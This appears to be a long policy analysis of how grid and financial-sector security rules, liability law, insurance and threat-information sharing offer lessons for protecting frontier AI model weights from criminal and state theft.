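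Until 2017, SWIFT largely left each bank to secure its own end of the connection. That year it published 16 mandatory controls for its members, and it has added more since. Members must separate their payment computers from the rest of the office network, restrict powerful accounts, use multifactor login, and check that nobody has tampered with the payment software. At first, each bank only had to declare whether it complied. Since 2021, someone independent of the staff responsible for the controls has had to confirm each declaration, though that person may work for the same bank. SWIFT can report members that don't comply to their regulators, and other banks can ask to see a bank's declaration before doing business with it.

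SWIFT said in 2019 that the typical fraudulent payment order had fallen from $10 million or more to between $250,000 and $2 million. The drop may mean that large thefts had become harder, but SWIFT was judging its own program, and it thought thieves had chosen smaller amounts to avoid notice. Banks had also become more alert after the widely reported Bangladesh theft, and they might have done so without mandatory controls.

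North Korea found easier targets than banks. In February 2025, its hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, according to the FBI. That was more than they had tried to take from Bangladesh Bank. The SWIFT controls may have made banks safer without reducing the total North Korea stole. An AI rule that covered only some labs could likewise send spies to the others. But a rule that covered every American lab would close off many of the alternatives, because far fewer companies hold frontier models than hold money.

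### Whether compliance displaces security

Security staff often complain that rules keep them busy with paperwork while attackers exploit problems the rules don't cover. Compliance does not guarantee security. The retailer Target passed its payment card audit in September 2013, and two months later thieves began stealing the details of about 40 million of its customers' cards.

*Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) examined the security gaps that remain when an organization follows the rules perfectly. Six researchers went line by line through the payment card standard, one of the CIP standards, and the US tax agency's rules for protecting tax data. They found 148 problems, including vague duties and outdated technology. Four experts who worked with the standards reviewed 49 of these problems and said they had seen 36 in practice, thought 10 more were plausible, and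 rejected three.

Stevens and colleagues assumed that companies would do exactly what the standards say and no more, though many companies do more. Still, all four experts had seen auditors use the standards as literal checklists. The researchers also found no clear way to report flaws in a standard, whereas researchers routinely report flaws in software. A regulator for weight security could avoid this problem at little expense by publishing an address for such reports and a deadline for answering them.

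A standard with gaps makes a company less secure than no standard would only if complying takes time or money away from something more useful. Sahin and colleagues collected several examples. One interviewee said that sorting security patches from other updates every 35 days, and documenting the work, was probably the industry's biggest waste of time. Another pointed out that the password rules require a mix of character types, which rules out the long, simple phrases that specialists now prefer. Fourteen of the 22 interviewees, including one who said that "99.9% effectiveness is still non-compliant", objected that utilities have to report every small lapse.

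Some statistical evidence for displacement comes from health care. In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (2014), Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson studied security investments and breaches at more than 2,000 American health care organizations. Organizations that invested before they had a breach later had fewer failures, but the benefit was smaller where outside rules had pushed them to invest. One explanation is that organizations forced to invest buy what will satisfy an auditor rather than what they need. Another is that organizations that invest voluntarily are better managed.

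Mandates do, however, lead to spending on basic defenses. In the SANS survey, 72% of respondents said that compliance had led to investment in logging, monitoring and detection, which are useful even without an audit. For *An Improvised Patchwork* (2021), Atkins and Lawson interviewed more than 40 policymakers and senior managers across several sectors. They found that the two main predictors of whether a sector's cybersecurity policy succeeded were pressure from regulators and how directly cyberattacks threatened a company's own operations. They judged policies from interviews and documents, without breach rates, but their result fits the economic argument that companies underspend on security when most of the harm would fall on outsiders.

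Both sides can be right, because a rule's effect depends on what a company would do without it. A checklist helps a utility with no security budget a great deal, but it adds little at a company that already does most of what it requires, and collecting evidence of compliance may take weeks of the best engineers' time. Frontier labs resemble the second company when the list contains basic controls such as multifactor login. Requiring them to document these controls in detail could take people away from building isolated networks, the work that matters most against a state. Labs have not finished that work on their own, so a rule that focused on it would be much less likely to displace useful effort.

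### The record against criminals

The standards have probably made ordinary cybercrime harder, though nobody can say by how much. Criminals rely heavily on old software flaws, stolen passwords and careless suppliers, and the grid and financial rules require defenses against all of these. The JPMorgan hackers got in because the bank was missing a login control that is now a common requirement. Some evidence on outcomes also supports the SWIFT controls and the breach laws, though the measured effect of the breach laws is small.

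Similar rules would have limited benefit for the leading labs, because OpenAI and Anthropic are already at or just below the level of security that should stop criminal gangs. Rules could still bring weaker labs, cloud companies and contractors up to that level. They could also stop a lab from letting its defenses slip as its priorities change or as AI makes criminals more capable.

### The record against states

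No evidence from either sector shows that a mandatory standard has kept a determined state out. The one clear case of a state entering a regulated company's network, at Wolf Creek, suggests that strict rules can protect the most important systems while the rest of the network remains open to intrusion. The CIP standards did not cover the systems broken into at Littleton. Bangladesh Bank had no comparable mandatory controls before the theft, and North Korea may have turned to other targets because of the controls SWIFT introduced later. States may also have carried out other successful intrusions that are still secret.

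But regulators wrote these rules mostly to raise a whole industry to a reasonable minimum, at a cost that small utilities and banks could bear. They did not design them to keep out a top intelligence service. A state getting past such a minimum is therefore weak evidence about a rule written for a few rich companies and built around isolated storage and hardware limits. No one has tried that kind of rule on a commercial industry of this type, so the record of the grid and finance cannot show whether it would work.

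The record is more informative about detection. Intruders who stayed as long as those in Littleton could have copied a two-terabyte model 13 times, even at one megabyte per second to stay well hidden. A faster thief might need less than six hours to copy it once. In the SANS survey, victims detected only 27% of their incidents that quickly, and that figure excludes incidents nobody noticed. A lab that relied on catching the thief would need to be far better at detecting intrusions than most industrial companies are.

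## Who pays for security and for its failure

Protecting weights from state attackers would cost far more than most utilities and banks have spent on security, so someone has to decide who pays. Someone also has to decide who compensates the people harmed if weights are stolen. A lab that expects to pay for that harm has more reason to prevent it.

### Who pays for protection

A regulated utility passes most of its security costs on to its customers. Regulators set its rates high enough to cover reasonable costs and a return on its investment. If the CIP standards require new sensors, the utility asks to include their cost in its rates, and its customers usually cannot switch to another company's power lines.

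Since 2023, FERC's *Cybersecurity Incentives* program has also offered a bonus for security spending that no rule requires. According to the trade publication Enlit, a utility can spread the expense over several years and earn a return on the part it has not yet recovered. A utility that spent $10 million, recovered it evenly over five years and earned 8% on the unrecovered balance would collect an extra $2.4 million, partly as compensation for the wait. FERC rejected a more generous version that would have added two percentage points to the return on equity.

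Utilities have made little use of the bonus, according to Morgan Lewis' *Why Haven't FERC Cybersecurity Incentives Incentivized Cybersecurity Investments by Electric Utilities* (2024). The bonus does not cover power sold at market prices unless the seller files a separate cost-based rate. A lab is in much the same position as a power plant that sells at market prices. The plant has to follow the CIP standards, but no regulator guarantees that it will recover what it spends to do so.

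Banks have no guarantee either, but they can spread the cost over an enormous business. JPMorgan spent $250 million on security in 2014, about a quarter of 1% of its revenue. The $1.9 billion that society wanted a lab to spend in the earlier invented example would be almost a tenth of revenue for a lab with $20 billion in revenue.

A government that wanted to share this cost could give the lab a grant, offer it a tax credit or pay more for secure models. In the same example, raising the lab's security spending to $1.9 billion would cost it about $940 million more than it would save in expected losses, so a grant covering that difference would leave the lab no worse off. The grant would have to be conditional on the lab reaching the required level.

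A tax credit would be a more expensive way to get the same result, because it would also subsidize spending the lab would have done anyway. For the lab to choose to spend $1.9 billion, the credit would have to cover 90% of all its security spending, at a cost to taxpayers of about $1.7 billion. A lab that makes a loss could not use an ordinary credit.

Paying for security through procurement suits labs that already sell to the government. Defense contractors can charge many security costs to contracts that reimburse their expenses, and a lab could do the same for a model it built for an agency. But if federal work is 5% of a lab's business, the lab is unlikely to secure the rest of its business on the same terms.

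Without public money, a lab's investors and customers bear the cost of security. If a rule bound every American lab, they could all raise prices, though cheap Chinese open-weight models would limit the increase. A fair argument for making labs pay is that they profit from building models that would be dangerous if stolen. But defending against foreign intelligence services is normally a government's job, and governments don't expect other companies to do it alone.

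### A lawsuit over stolen weights

Suppose hackers working for a foreign state steal a lab's weights and use the model to attack a hospital. Equipment fails, a patient dies, and clinics that depend on the hospital's systems lose a week's income. The hackers are out of reach, so the patient's family and the clinics sue the lab. No American court is known to have decided such a case.

Their best claim is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care to avoid harming others. Product liability would be easier to prove in some states, but it covers only products that a company sells or distributes. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a lab storing its weights is not selling or distributing them.

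#### Duty and breach

The family first has to show that the lab owed the patient a duty of care. Ramakrishnan thinks it did, because negligence law covers people who carelessly enable a crime as well as those who cause harm directly. He cites a case brought by the widow of one of the five people killed by anthrax letters in 2001. She sued the US government, arguing that the anthrax had come from an army laboratory with poor security. In 2008, Florida's highest court held that a laboratory handling such material has a duty to guard against its theft.

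Weights are less obviously dangerous than anthrax, and courts sometimes refuse for policy reasons to recognize a duty of care. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung note in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that some courts have protected gun makers from suits over foreseeable shootings, and expect states to differ about AI too.

The family must then show that the lab was careless. American judges often compare the cost of a missing precaution with the expected harm it would have prevented. In the invented example, the extra security would have saved society about three times what it cost, so the lab was negligent even though it spent what made the most business sense. In principle, negligence law corrects the underspending that the economic model predicts.

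A jury would look for a specific mistake. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts treat a departure from industry standards as strong evidence of negligence, and the violation of a safety law as even stronger evidence. Evidence of a forgotten checkpoint on an unregistered server would greatly help the family's case. If the lab had done as much as its competitors, the family would have a harder case but could still win, because a court can find a whole industry careless. A federal court did so in 1932, in a case about tugboats without radios that had missed a storm warning. The lab would reply that nobody yet knows how to keep out the most capable states, as Anthropic has said publicly.

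#### Causation and the thief's crime

To connect the lab's mistake to the death, the family must also show that better security would have stopped the theft, that the hackers used the stolen model, and that they could not have done the same damage with a freely available one.

Judges can be flexible about proof that a missing precaution led to a theft. Ramakrishnan describes a federal appeals decision that lets a jury infer causation when carelessness made a certain kind of accident more likely and that kind of accident then happened. But this would not help much in identifying the model used in an attack. A stolen copy runs on the hackers' own machines, so the lab has no logs of its use. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that victims may never learn that AI was involved.

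The lab's lawyers would also argue that the lab isn't liable because the hackers' crime came between its carelessness and the harm. But under a widely followed legal principle, a crime does not excuse a defendant whose carelessness was failing to guard against that crime, and weight security is supposed to prevent theft. Labs' own warnings about espionage would also make it hard to call the theft unforeseeable.

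*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) discusses the same defense for developers whose users trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. The article would allow it only when the trick was sophisticated, since a developer should not benefit from weak safeguards. Applied to theft, this rule would protect a lab that lost its weights to a sophisticated attack, but not one that left an administrator's account without multifactor authentication.

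#### The clinics' lost income

The clinics have a different problem, which is that negligence law usually gives nothing to someone who has only lost money. It mainly covers injury and property damage, because otherwise one accident could produce claims from every business in a city. Ramakrishnan lists only narrow exceptions. Most cyberattacks cause mainly financial losses, so this rule would exclude many of the people a stolen model might harm.

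The clinics would probably lose because the lab owed them no duty, and the family would probably lose because it could not prove which model the hackers had used. If only a small fraction of the harm leads to successful claims, the threat of lawsuits gives a lab little reason to spend more on security.

#### What a statute could change

Congress could let victims recover financial losses, at least up to a limit. It could also shift the burden of proof to any lab that broke a security standard and lost its weights, which would then have to show that its model played no part in a later attack. That might be unfair, since the lab, like the victim, has no access to the stolen copy. As a compromise, Congress could let courts rely on a government agency's finding about which model the attackers used, though intelligence agencies may not want to reveal how they know.

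Ramakrishnan also suggests making a lab pay damages beyond the victims' losses if it had not looked for harm or disclosed it. The same could apply to a lab that suffered a catastrophe after omitting a precaution that a comparable lab used, and its directors could be personally liable.

These extra damages address a serious side effect of liability. Like heavy fines, liability discourages companies from looking for their own failures. Ramakrishnan concludes that no change to liability would fully remove the incentive not to look, and that labs need binding rules and independent checks in advance.

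### Equifax

In 2017, hackers got into Equifax, a company that keeps Americans' credit records, through a software flaw it had not patched, and copied personal data on about 147 million people. In July 2019, Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million, and up to $700 million, to settle with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the states. The minimum was less than $4 per person affected, but about a sixth of Equifax's annual revenue.

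The settlement also required Equifax's board to certify the company's security program every year and an outside assessor to review it every two years. To settle a related class action, Equifax promised to spend at least $1 billion on security and technology over five years. That spending may have protected more people than the compensation did. Many claimants who had expected $125 received far less because too many people applied for a limited pool of money.

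In 2020, US prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military with the Equifax theft, so the breach is a rare example of a company paying heavily after a state stole from it. But Equifax was easier to hold responsible than a lab would be. It knew whose data it had lost, while a lab whose weights were stolen would not know who might later be harmed. The law also required Equifax to notify the people affected, and its failure to install a patch was an obvious mistake. Before the settlement, a judge had let the consumers' negligence claims go ahead.

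### Who pays for card fraud

Contracts and a few laws settle in advance who bears the losses from card fraud, because the losses are too numerous and too small to sue over individually. Federal law caps a cardholder's loss from unauthorized credit card use at $50, and card networks usually waive even that. The bank that issued the card generally bears the loss when a thief uses it in a shop, while the seller usually bears it for fraudulent online purchases.

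The card networks have changed this division to improve security. Until October 2015, American banks usually paid for fraud with counterfeit cards. From then on, the loss fell on whichever side, the bank or the shop, had not switched to chip cards, which are much harder to copy. A shop with an old terminal had to pay for fraud that a new terminal would have stopped. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud fell by about three-quarters within a few years at shops that made the switch, though some criminals moved online.

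Courts often refuse to award damages for losses that contracts do not cover. After hackers stole card data from the grocery chain Schnucks, banks sued the company to recover the cost of replacing cards and refunding customers. In 2018, a federal appeals court rejected the suit because the banks had suffered only financial losses and already had remedies under the card networks' rules.

Labs and cloud companies could use contracts in the same way. A lab could require its cloud provider to pay an agreed sum if weights leaked from the provider's servers, which would avoid a dispute about how much the theft had cost. This would encourage the provider to improve its security, but it would not compensate third parties that the thief later attacked.

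### Why utilities rarely pay for blackouts

The grid relies on liability much less than finance does. A utility's tariff, the document that sets its rates and terms, often bars customers from suing over an outage unless the utility was grossly negligent, which means far more carelessness than an ordinary mistake involves. State regulators accept this because lawsuits over a large blackout could bankrupt the utility, and customers would eventually pay through higher rates.

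New York City's 1977 blackout shows how far a utility's protection from liability can go. A jury found that the power company, Consolidated Edison, had been grossly negligent, and a grocery chain recovered its losses. But an elderly tenant who fell on a dark staircase recovered nothing from the company. His landlord was the customer for the lighting there, and in 1985 New York's highest court held that the company owed the tenant no duty. The court was worried about unlimited claims from millions of people.

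Utilities accept extensive regulation in return for this protection. Inspectors check their security, and state commissions can refuse to let them charge customers for wasteful spending. Giving labs similar protection without similar oversight would remove one source of pressure without replacing it.

### The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

Government agencies can sometimes act where private victims cannot. The FTC, for example, does not have to wait for a victim who can prove causation. For more than 20 years, it has enforced a general ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices against companies with poor data security.

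In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards and marketing (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). On 26 October, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic told investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models.

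The inquiry concerns harm to consumers, and neither report mentions stolen weights, but the same law could apply to their theft. If a lab told customers that its weights were safe from criminals when it knew they were not, the FTC could call the claim deceptive. It could also call weak security unfair if it was likely to cause consumers substantial harm that they could not avoid and that was not outweighed by any benefit.

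The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It can order the company to improve its security, but in 2018 a federal appeals court threw out such an order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because it demanded reasonable security without specifying what that meant. A written standard for securing model weights would make these orders easier to defend in court.

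### Three ways to arrange liability

Lawmakers could replace ordinary negligence with a system designed for rare, very large losses. These systems differ in what victims must prove and how much of the harm the lab pays for.

| Design | Existing example | What a victim has to prove | What the lab pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | Strict liability for blasting with explosives | The stolen model caused the harm | All the harm, until its insurance and assets run out |
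| Safe harbor | Ohio's 2018 data security law | Carelessness and causation | Nothing, if it proves that it met the standard |
| Capped liability with a pooled fund | The Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power | The accident caused the harm | Its own insurance, plus a share of a fund that all operators pay into |

#### Strict liability with compulsory insurance

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts already apply this rule to some unusually dangerous activities, and Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* recommends extending it to advanced AI. The family in the hospital case would then no longer have to prove that the lab was careless, though they would still have to prove which model the hackers used.

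Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability can fail when the damage exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a lab worth less than $1 trillion can choose between a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage and a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt it, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer option. Under a negligence standard, a lab that chose the safer option might convince a jury that it had been careful, and so survive.

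Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* proposes punitive damages to deal with harms too large for any company or insurer to cover. In a case over a smaller harm, a court could make the lab pay extra for having risked a catastrophe. This works only if such cases reach court, and most thefts of weights probably would not.

Compulsory insurance would guarantee victims some compensation and could give insurers a reason to monitor labs' security. But little cover is available. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that OpenAI can get only about $300 million and that specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million. OpenAI's cover would pay 0.3% of a $100 billion loss. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests also requiring labs to issue catastrophe bonds. Investors would put up money in advance and receive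 regular payments from the lab, but they would lose their money if a defined disaster occurred. An undetected theft would not trigger the bond.

Insurers may also be poor judges of security. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) found that most cyber insurers set prices by a company's revenue and industry. They rely on questionnaires, which can record that a company uses multifactor login but miss old accounts it forgot to cover. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers with helping to make multifactor login standard. Insurers can spread basic controls that are easy to ask about, but leading labs already have these, and judging an isolated network takes expertise that few insurers have.

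#### A safe harbor for meeting a standard

Ohio's law protects a company from some lawsuits over stolen personal data if it has a written security program that reasonably follows a recognized standard, such as NIST's framework. The company has to prove this in court. If the standard is revised, the company has a year to comply with the new version. The law does not oblige anyone to follow a standard, and it would not cover model weights.

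A similar law for labs would reward good security, give labs certainty about what a court expects, and encourage them to keep the records they need to prove compliance. But a safe harbor set at SL3 would protect a lab from claims after the kind of state theft that SL3 cannot stop. Van der Merwe and colleagues urge legislators to be cautious, since courts normally treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability.

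A safe harbor may also be too small a reward to matter. It is valuable only if the company would otherwise expect to lose in court, and most claims over stolen weights would probably fail anyway. The protection would be worth little unless lawmakers first made those claims easier to win.

#### Capped liability and a pooled fund

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies would not build nuclear power plants if one accident could bankrupt them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 large reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. The insurance, these contributions and a possible 5% surcharge provide about $16.3 billion for each accident. Congress would decide whether to pay for anything beyond that. After a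 severe release of radiation, plant owners give up most of their legal defenses, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

No accident has yet required the pooled fund. Claims from the largest American nuclear accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, came to about $71 million, which private insurance covered. Critics call the liability cap a subsidy, because the industry does not pay the full cost of the worst accidents. Damage to the public from the Fukushima disaster in Japan exceeded $90 billion.

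A fund for AI would have far fewer contributors than the nuclear one. If six labs had to raise the same $15 billion, each would owe $2.5 billion, which would give every lab a strong interest in its rivals' security. After Three Mile Island, nuclear companies set up an organization to inspect each other's plants, partly because one company's accident could damage them all. But frontier labs compete on technology far more than those companies did and would be unlikely to let rivals examine their networks, so an independent inspector would have to do it.

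A scheme like Price-Anderson would also not solve the problem of causation. A radiation leak is measurable and comes from a known plant, while an attack with a stolen model may look like any other attack. Victims could draw on the fund only if someone traced the attack to the lab's model, even though the liability cap would protect the lab in every case.

### Whether insurers would cover an attack by a state

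Insurance policies usually exclude war, and insurers have tried to apply that exclusion to hacking. In 2017, the NotPetya malware, which the United States attributed to the Russian military, spread from Ukraine around the world. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion, and its insurers refused to pay. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court held that their war exclusion did not apply, and the insurers later settled.

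Insurers responded by rewriting the exclusions. Since March 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function or defend itself. A quiet theft of weights might not meet that description, so a policy could still pay for the investigation. If the thieves later used the model to shut down a power grid, the exclusion would probably apply. Schwarcz and Wolff report that many cyber insurers exclude state-sponsored attacks more broadly. A lab would therefore have the least cover against state-backed attackers, which are the hardest for it to stop. Cyber policies also usually exclude the value of stolen trade secrets.

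Price-Anderson has a similar gap, since it excludes claims arising from an act of war. After the September 2001 terrorist attacks, however, Congress agreed to share insurers' losses from future attacks because too few insurers would sell cover without help. CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a similar, layered backstop for catastrophic AI losses. This could weaken a lab's reasons to protect its weights, because the government would pay for part of the failure. The government could limit this effect by covering only labs that had met its security standard and passed its test attacks, and by making every lab pay a substantial amount of any loss before the government contributes.

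## How threat information is shared

A warning that helps a lab prevent a theft is worth more to it than an insurance payment afterwards. A lab that learns how spies entered a competitor's network can look for the same weakness in its own. But the agencies and companies that hold such information often have reasons not to share it. In 2015, Congress passed a law meant to make them more willing to share. The law will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it.

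### Where a warning stalls

Suppose an American spy agency intercepts a message showing that a foreign service has found a flaw in a remote-access program and plans to use it to reach a lab's training cluster. The lab mainly needs the name of the program. But the agency will classify the message, because if the lab suddenly stopped using the program, the foreign service might guess that someone was intercepting its messages. An official can write a version that hides the source, but other officials have to approve it, and each detail they remove makes the warning less useful.

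The agency could instead brief a lab employee who has a security clearance. This is quicker, but the employee is not allowed to share the secret with the engineers who would have to disconnect the software, and few of them could get clearances in time.

Even a public warning can fail to alert a victim. In May 2023, the United States and its allies published a description of how the hacking group Volt Typhoon operates. The group was already inside the Littleton utility's network, but the utility did not find out until the FBI phoned six months later. Such a warning helps only companies with the staff and sensors to search for what it describes, and frontier labs have more of both than a small utility does.

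A breached company may stay silent because its lawyers expect lawsuits, its managers don't want competitors to know, and a regulator may treat the report as an admission of fault. While the company hesitates, the intruders can use the same method on someone else. GAO reported in 2023 that limits on sharing classified information and companies' reluctance had long hindered sharing, and that the government lacked good measures of how well its sharing programs worked.

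### How utilities share

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) collects reports from companies in one industry and warns the others, usually without naming the victim. NERC runs the electricity industry's center, the E-ISAC, which serves well over a thousand organizations. In 2023 it received about 2,800 reports of gunfire, vandalism and other physical threats, about 3% of which involved an outage or other disruption.

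NERC both runs the E-ISAC and enforces the security standards, so a utility might fear that reporting a break-in to the E-ISAC would lead an inspector to ask why it had not patched the system. NERC therefore forbids E-ISAC staff to pass what companies share to its enforcement staff. This rule covers only what the utility tells the E-ISAC, and regulators still expect the utility to report any violation separately.

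The Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP) gets around the problem of clearances. Instead of bringing secrets to the utility, it brings the utility's data to people who already know the secrets:

1. A sensor at the edge of the utility's business network records data about the traffic passing through.
2. The sensor sends this data, encrypted, to a Department of Energy laboratory.
3. Analysts there compare it with classified intelligence about foreign hackers.
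4. If they find a match, they warn the utility without revealing how they recognized the intruder.

The utilities in CRISP serve more than three-quarters of electricity customers in the continental United States. But members have to help pay for the program, which discourages small utilities from joining. Sensors at the edge of a business network also detect little of what happens deeper inside. In addition, Volt Typhoon sends its traffic through hijacked home and office routers, so it seems to come from ordinary American internet addresses.

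A similar program could check an AI lab's traffic without requiring security clearances for its engineers. The sensors would suit the lab's research network better than its public chatbot, because customers might object if a federal laboratory could see who was connecting.

Every two years, the E-ISAC also runs GridEx, an exercise in which utilities and government agencies respond to simulated cyber and physical attacks. More than 250 organizations took part in 2023. Companies learn whom to call and what they would need to know, which is hard to work out during a real attack. However, NERC writes the public reports on its own exercise, and the reports do not measure whether utilities now stop more attacks.

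### How banks share

The financial industry's information-sharing center, FS-ISAC, was founded in 1999 and belongs to its members rather than to a regulator. Its members operate in about 75 countries. A bank can post a warning anonymously and label it to show how widely others may share it. When hackers flooded American banks' websites with traffic in 2012 and 2013, the banks used the center to exchange details as the attacks moved from one bank to the next. US prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over the attacks.

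In 2016, eight of the largest American banks set up a second, much smaller center to share more sensitive analysis with each other and the government. Energy companies later joined it. The center is probably the closest precedent for frontier labs, because a few direct competitors chose to cooperate on security. But those banks owe each other huge sums every day, so a successful attack on one could quickly hurt the others. They had also already worked together in FS-ISAC for 17 years.

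Outside reviewers have rarely measured whether sharing threat information prevents attacks. In 2024, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security examined the government's automated system for exchanging technical signs of an attack, such as the internet addresses that hackers use. The volume of information shared through the system had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because a federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns.

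*A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) compared what two leading commercial threat intelligence services knew about the same 22 hacking groups and found that their lists of technical signs of the groups' activity barely overlapped. Each service apparently saw only a small part of what the hackers did. That is a good argument for pooling information, and it also means a lab that has heard no warnings should not assume it is safe.

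### When companies have to report

Voluntary sharing often misses the incidents that embarrass a company most, so regulators require reports of some of them.

| Rule | Deadline | What a company has to report | Whether a quiet theft of data counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid standard CIP-008 | One hour for a successful attack, the end of the next day for an attempt | A compromise of certain systems that matter to the grid | Yes, if the thief broke into one of those systems |
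| Federal bank regulators' 2021 rule | 36 hours | An incident that seriously disrupts the bank or is reasonably likely to | Usually not, though separate guidance covers customers' data |
| CIRCIA, as proposed in 2024 | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom payment | A substantial cyber incident, including a serious loss of confidentiality | Yes, if it is serious enough |

The deadlines start when the company recognizes the incident, so none of these rules helps if the company never notices one. The bank rule requires very little detail, and a phone call is enough. It is meant to let regulators find out early whether a problem could spread to other banks, and the regulators expected only about 150 reports a year.

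The definition of a reportable incident can matter more than the deadline. An earlier version of the grid standard required utilities to report an attack only if it disrupted the grid's operation. NERC counted no reportable incidents in 2015 or 2016, although a DHS response team handled 59 cyber incidents in the energy sector in 2016. FERC pointed this out when it ordered a broader definition in 2018. California's SB 53 has a similar weakness, since a theft of weights counts only if someone is injured or killed.

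#### CIRCIA

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but companies do not have to report anything under it until CISA finishes the detailed rule. CISA missed its legal deadline and then aimed for September 2026 (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). It sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October (Paubox, *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House*, 2026), and the rule was still awaiting review on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

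Companies worry about having to file another report on top of those already required. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* explains that a single incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told Federal News Network that "a lot of attention" had gone into making the final CIRCIA rule fit existing requirements.

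CIRCIA could become the first federal law to require a lab to report stolen weights before anyone is hurt. The 2024 proposed rule covered larger companies in any critical infrastructure sector, and a big lab could count as part of the information technology sector even if the president never designated AI as its own sector. The final rule could be narrower. CIRCIA also bars regulators from using a report as the sole basis for punishing the company that sent it, which should make companies more candid.

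### The 2015 act and its repeated expiry

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 does not require anyone to share. It removes several legal risks for companies that share technical signs of a threat, or ways to defend against one, for a security purpose:

- Nobody can sue a company for sharing this information if it followed the act's procedures, which include removing irrelevant personal data.
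- Competitors that exchange this information do not violate antitrust law, though the act gives no cover for fixing prices or dividing up a market.
- Members of the public cannot obtain the information from the government under freedom of information laws.
- Regulators cannot use it to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities.

The act expired on 30 September 2025 during a dispute over government funding, and companies went without its protections for several weeks. Congress restored it until 30 January 2026, then moved to extend it to 30 September, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. The latest stopgap funding bill extended it to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

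Both parties support a longer renewal, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked one because he wants to add limits on how officials can pressure social media companies (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress in November to use the annual defense bill to extend the act to 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026).

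Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that, despite the uncertainty, he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations that had not started sharing or had planned to share more. Frontier labs are new to sharing, so they may be more affected than banks, which have been sharing for 25 years.

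Other parts of the system have weakened. Daniel said CISA was sending fewer alerts, which he attributed to staff and budget cuts. In 2025, DHS closed the council that had let companies and officials discuss threats privately. In February 2026, FDD was still urging DHS to launch the planned replacement.

### What exists for AI labs

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI, led by DHS. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that seven months later, a CISA official described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and gave no completion date. He told an industry audience that the government wanted to "get that relationship right", according to Cybersecurity Dive. No launch has been made public since.

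An industry can start an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) without being designated critical infrastructure. The space industry has had one since 2019, although the government has never designated space a critical infrastructure sector. Americans for Responsible Innovation blames AI's lack of sharing arrangements on its lack of designation, but the labs could start a center now. Designation would give that center a lead agency to work with.

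The clearinghouse that President Trump ordered in June 2026 started in July under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) says that it has begun to collect software flaws from across industries and decide which are most urgent. According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), AI developers and companies that run essential services exchange the flaws they have found to avoid duplicating each other's work. Officials did not say which developers take part.

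Gold Eagle can coordinate repairs but cannot order them. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), the administration had not explained at the launch which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. The second omission is serious because a spy would want a collection of unrepaired flaws almost as much as a model. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises overblown, though they thought Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to patch first.

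Gold Eagle could help a lab if someone else found a flaw in software the lab uses. But the White House order that created it, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), assigns it only software vulnerabilities. Gold Eagle has no stated role in warning a lab that a foreign intelligence service is recruiting one of its engineers or targeting its cloud provider.

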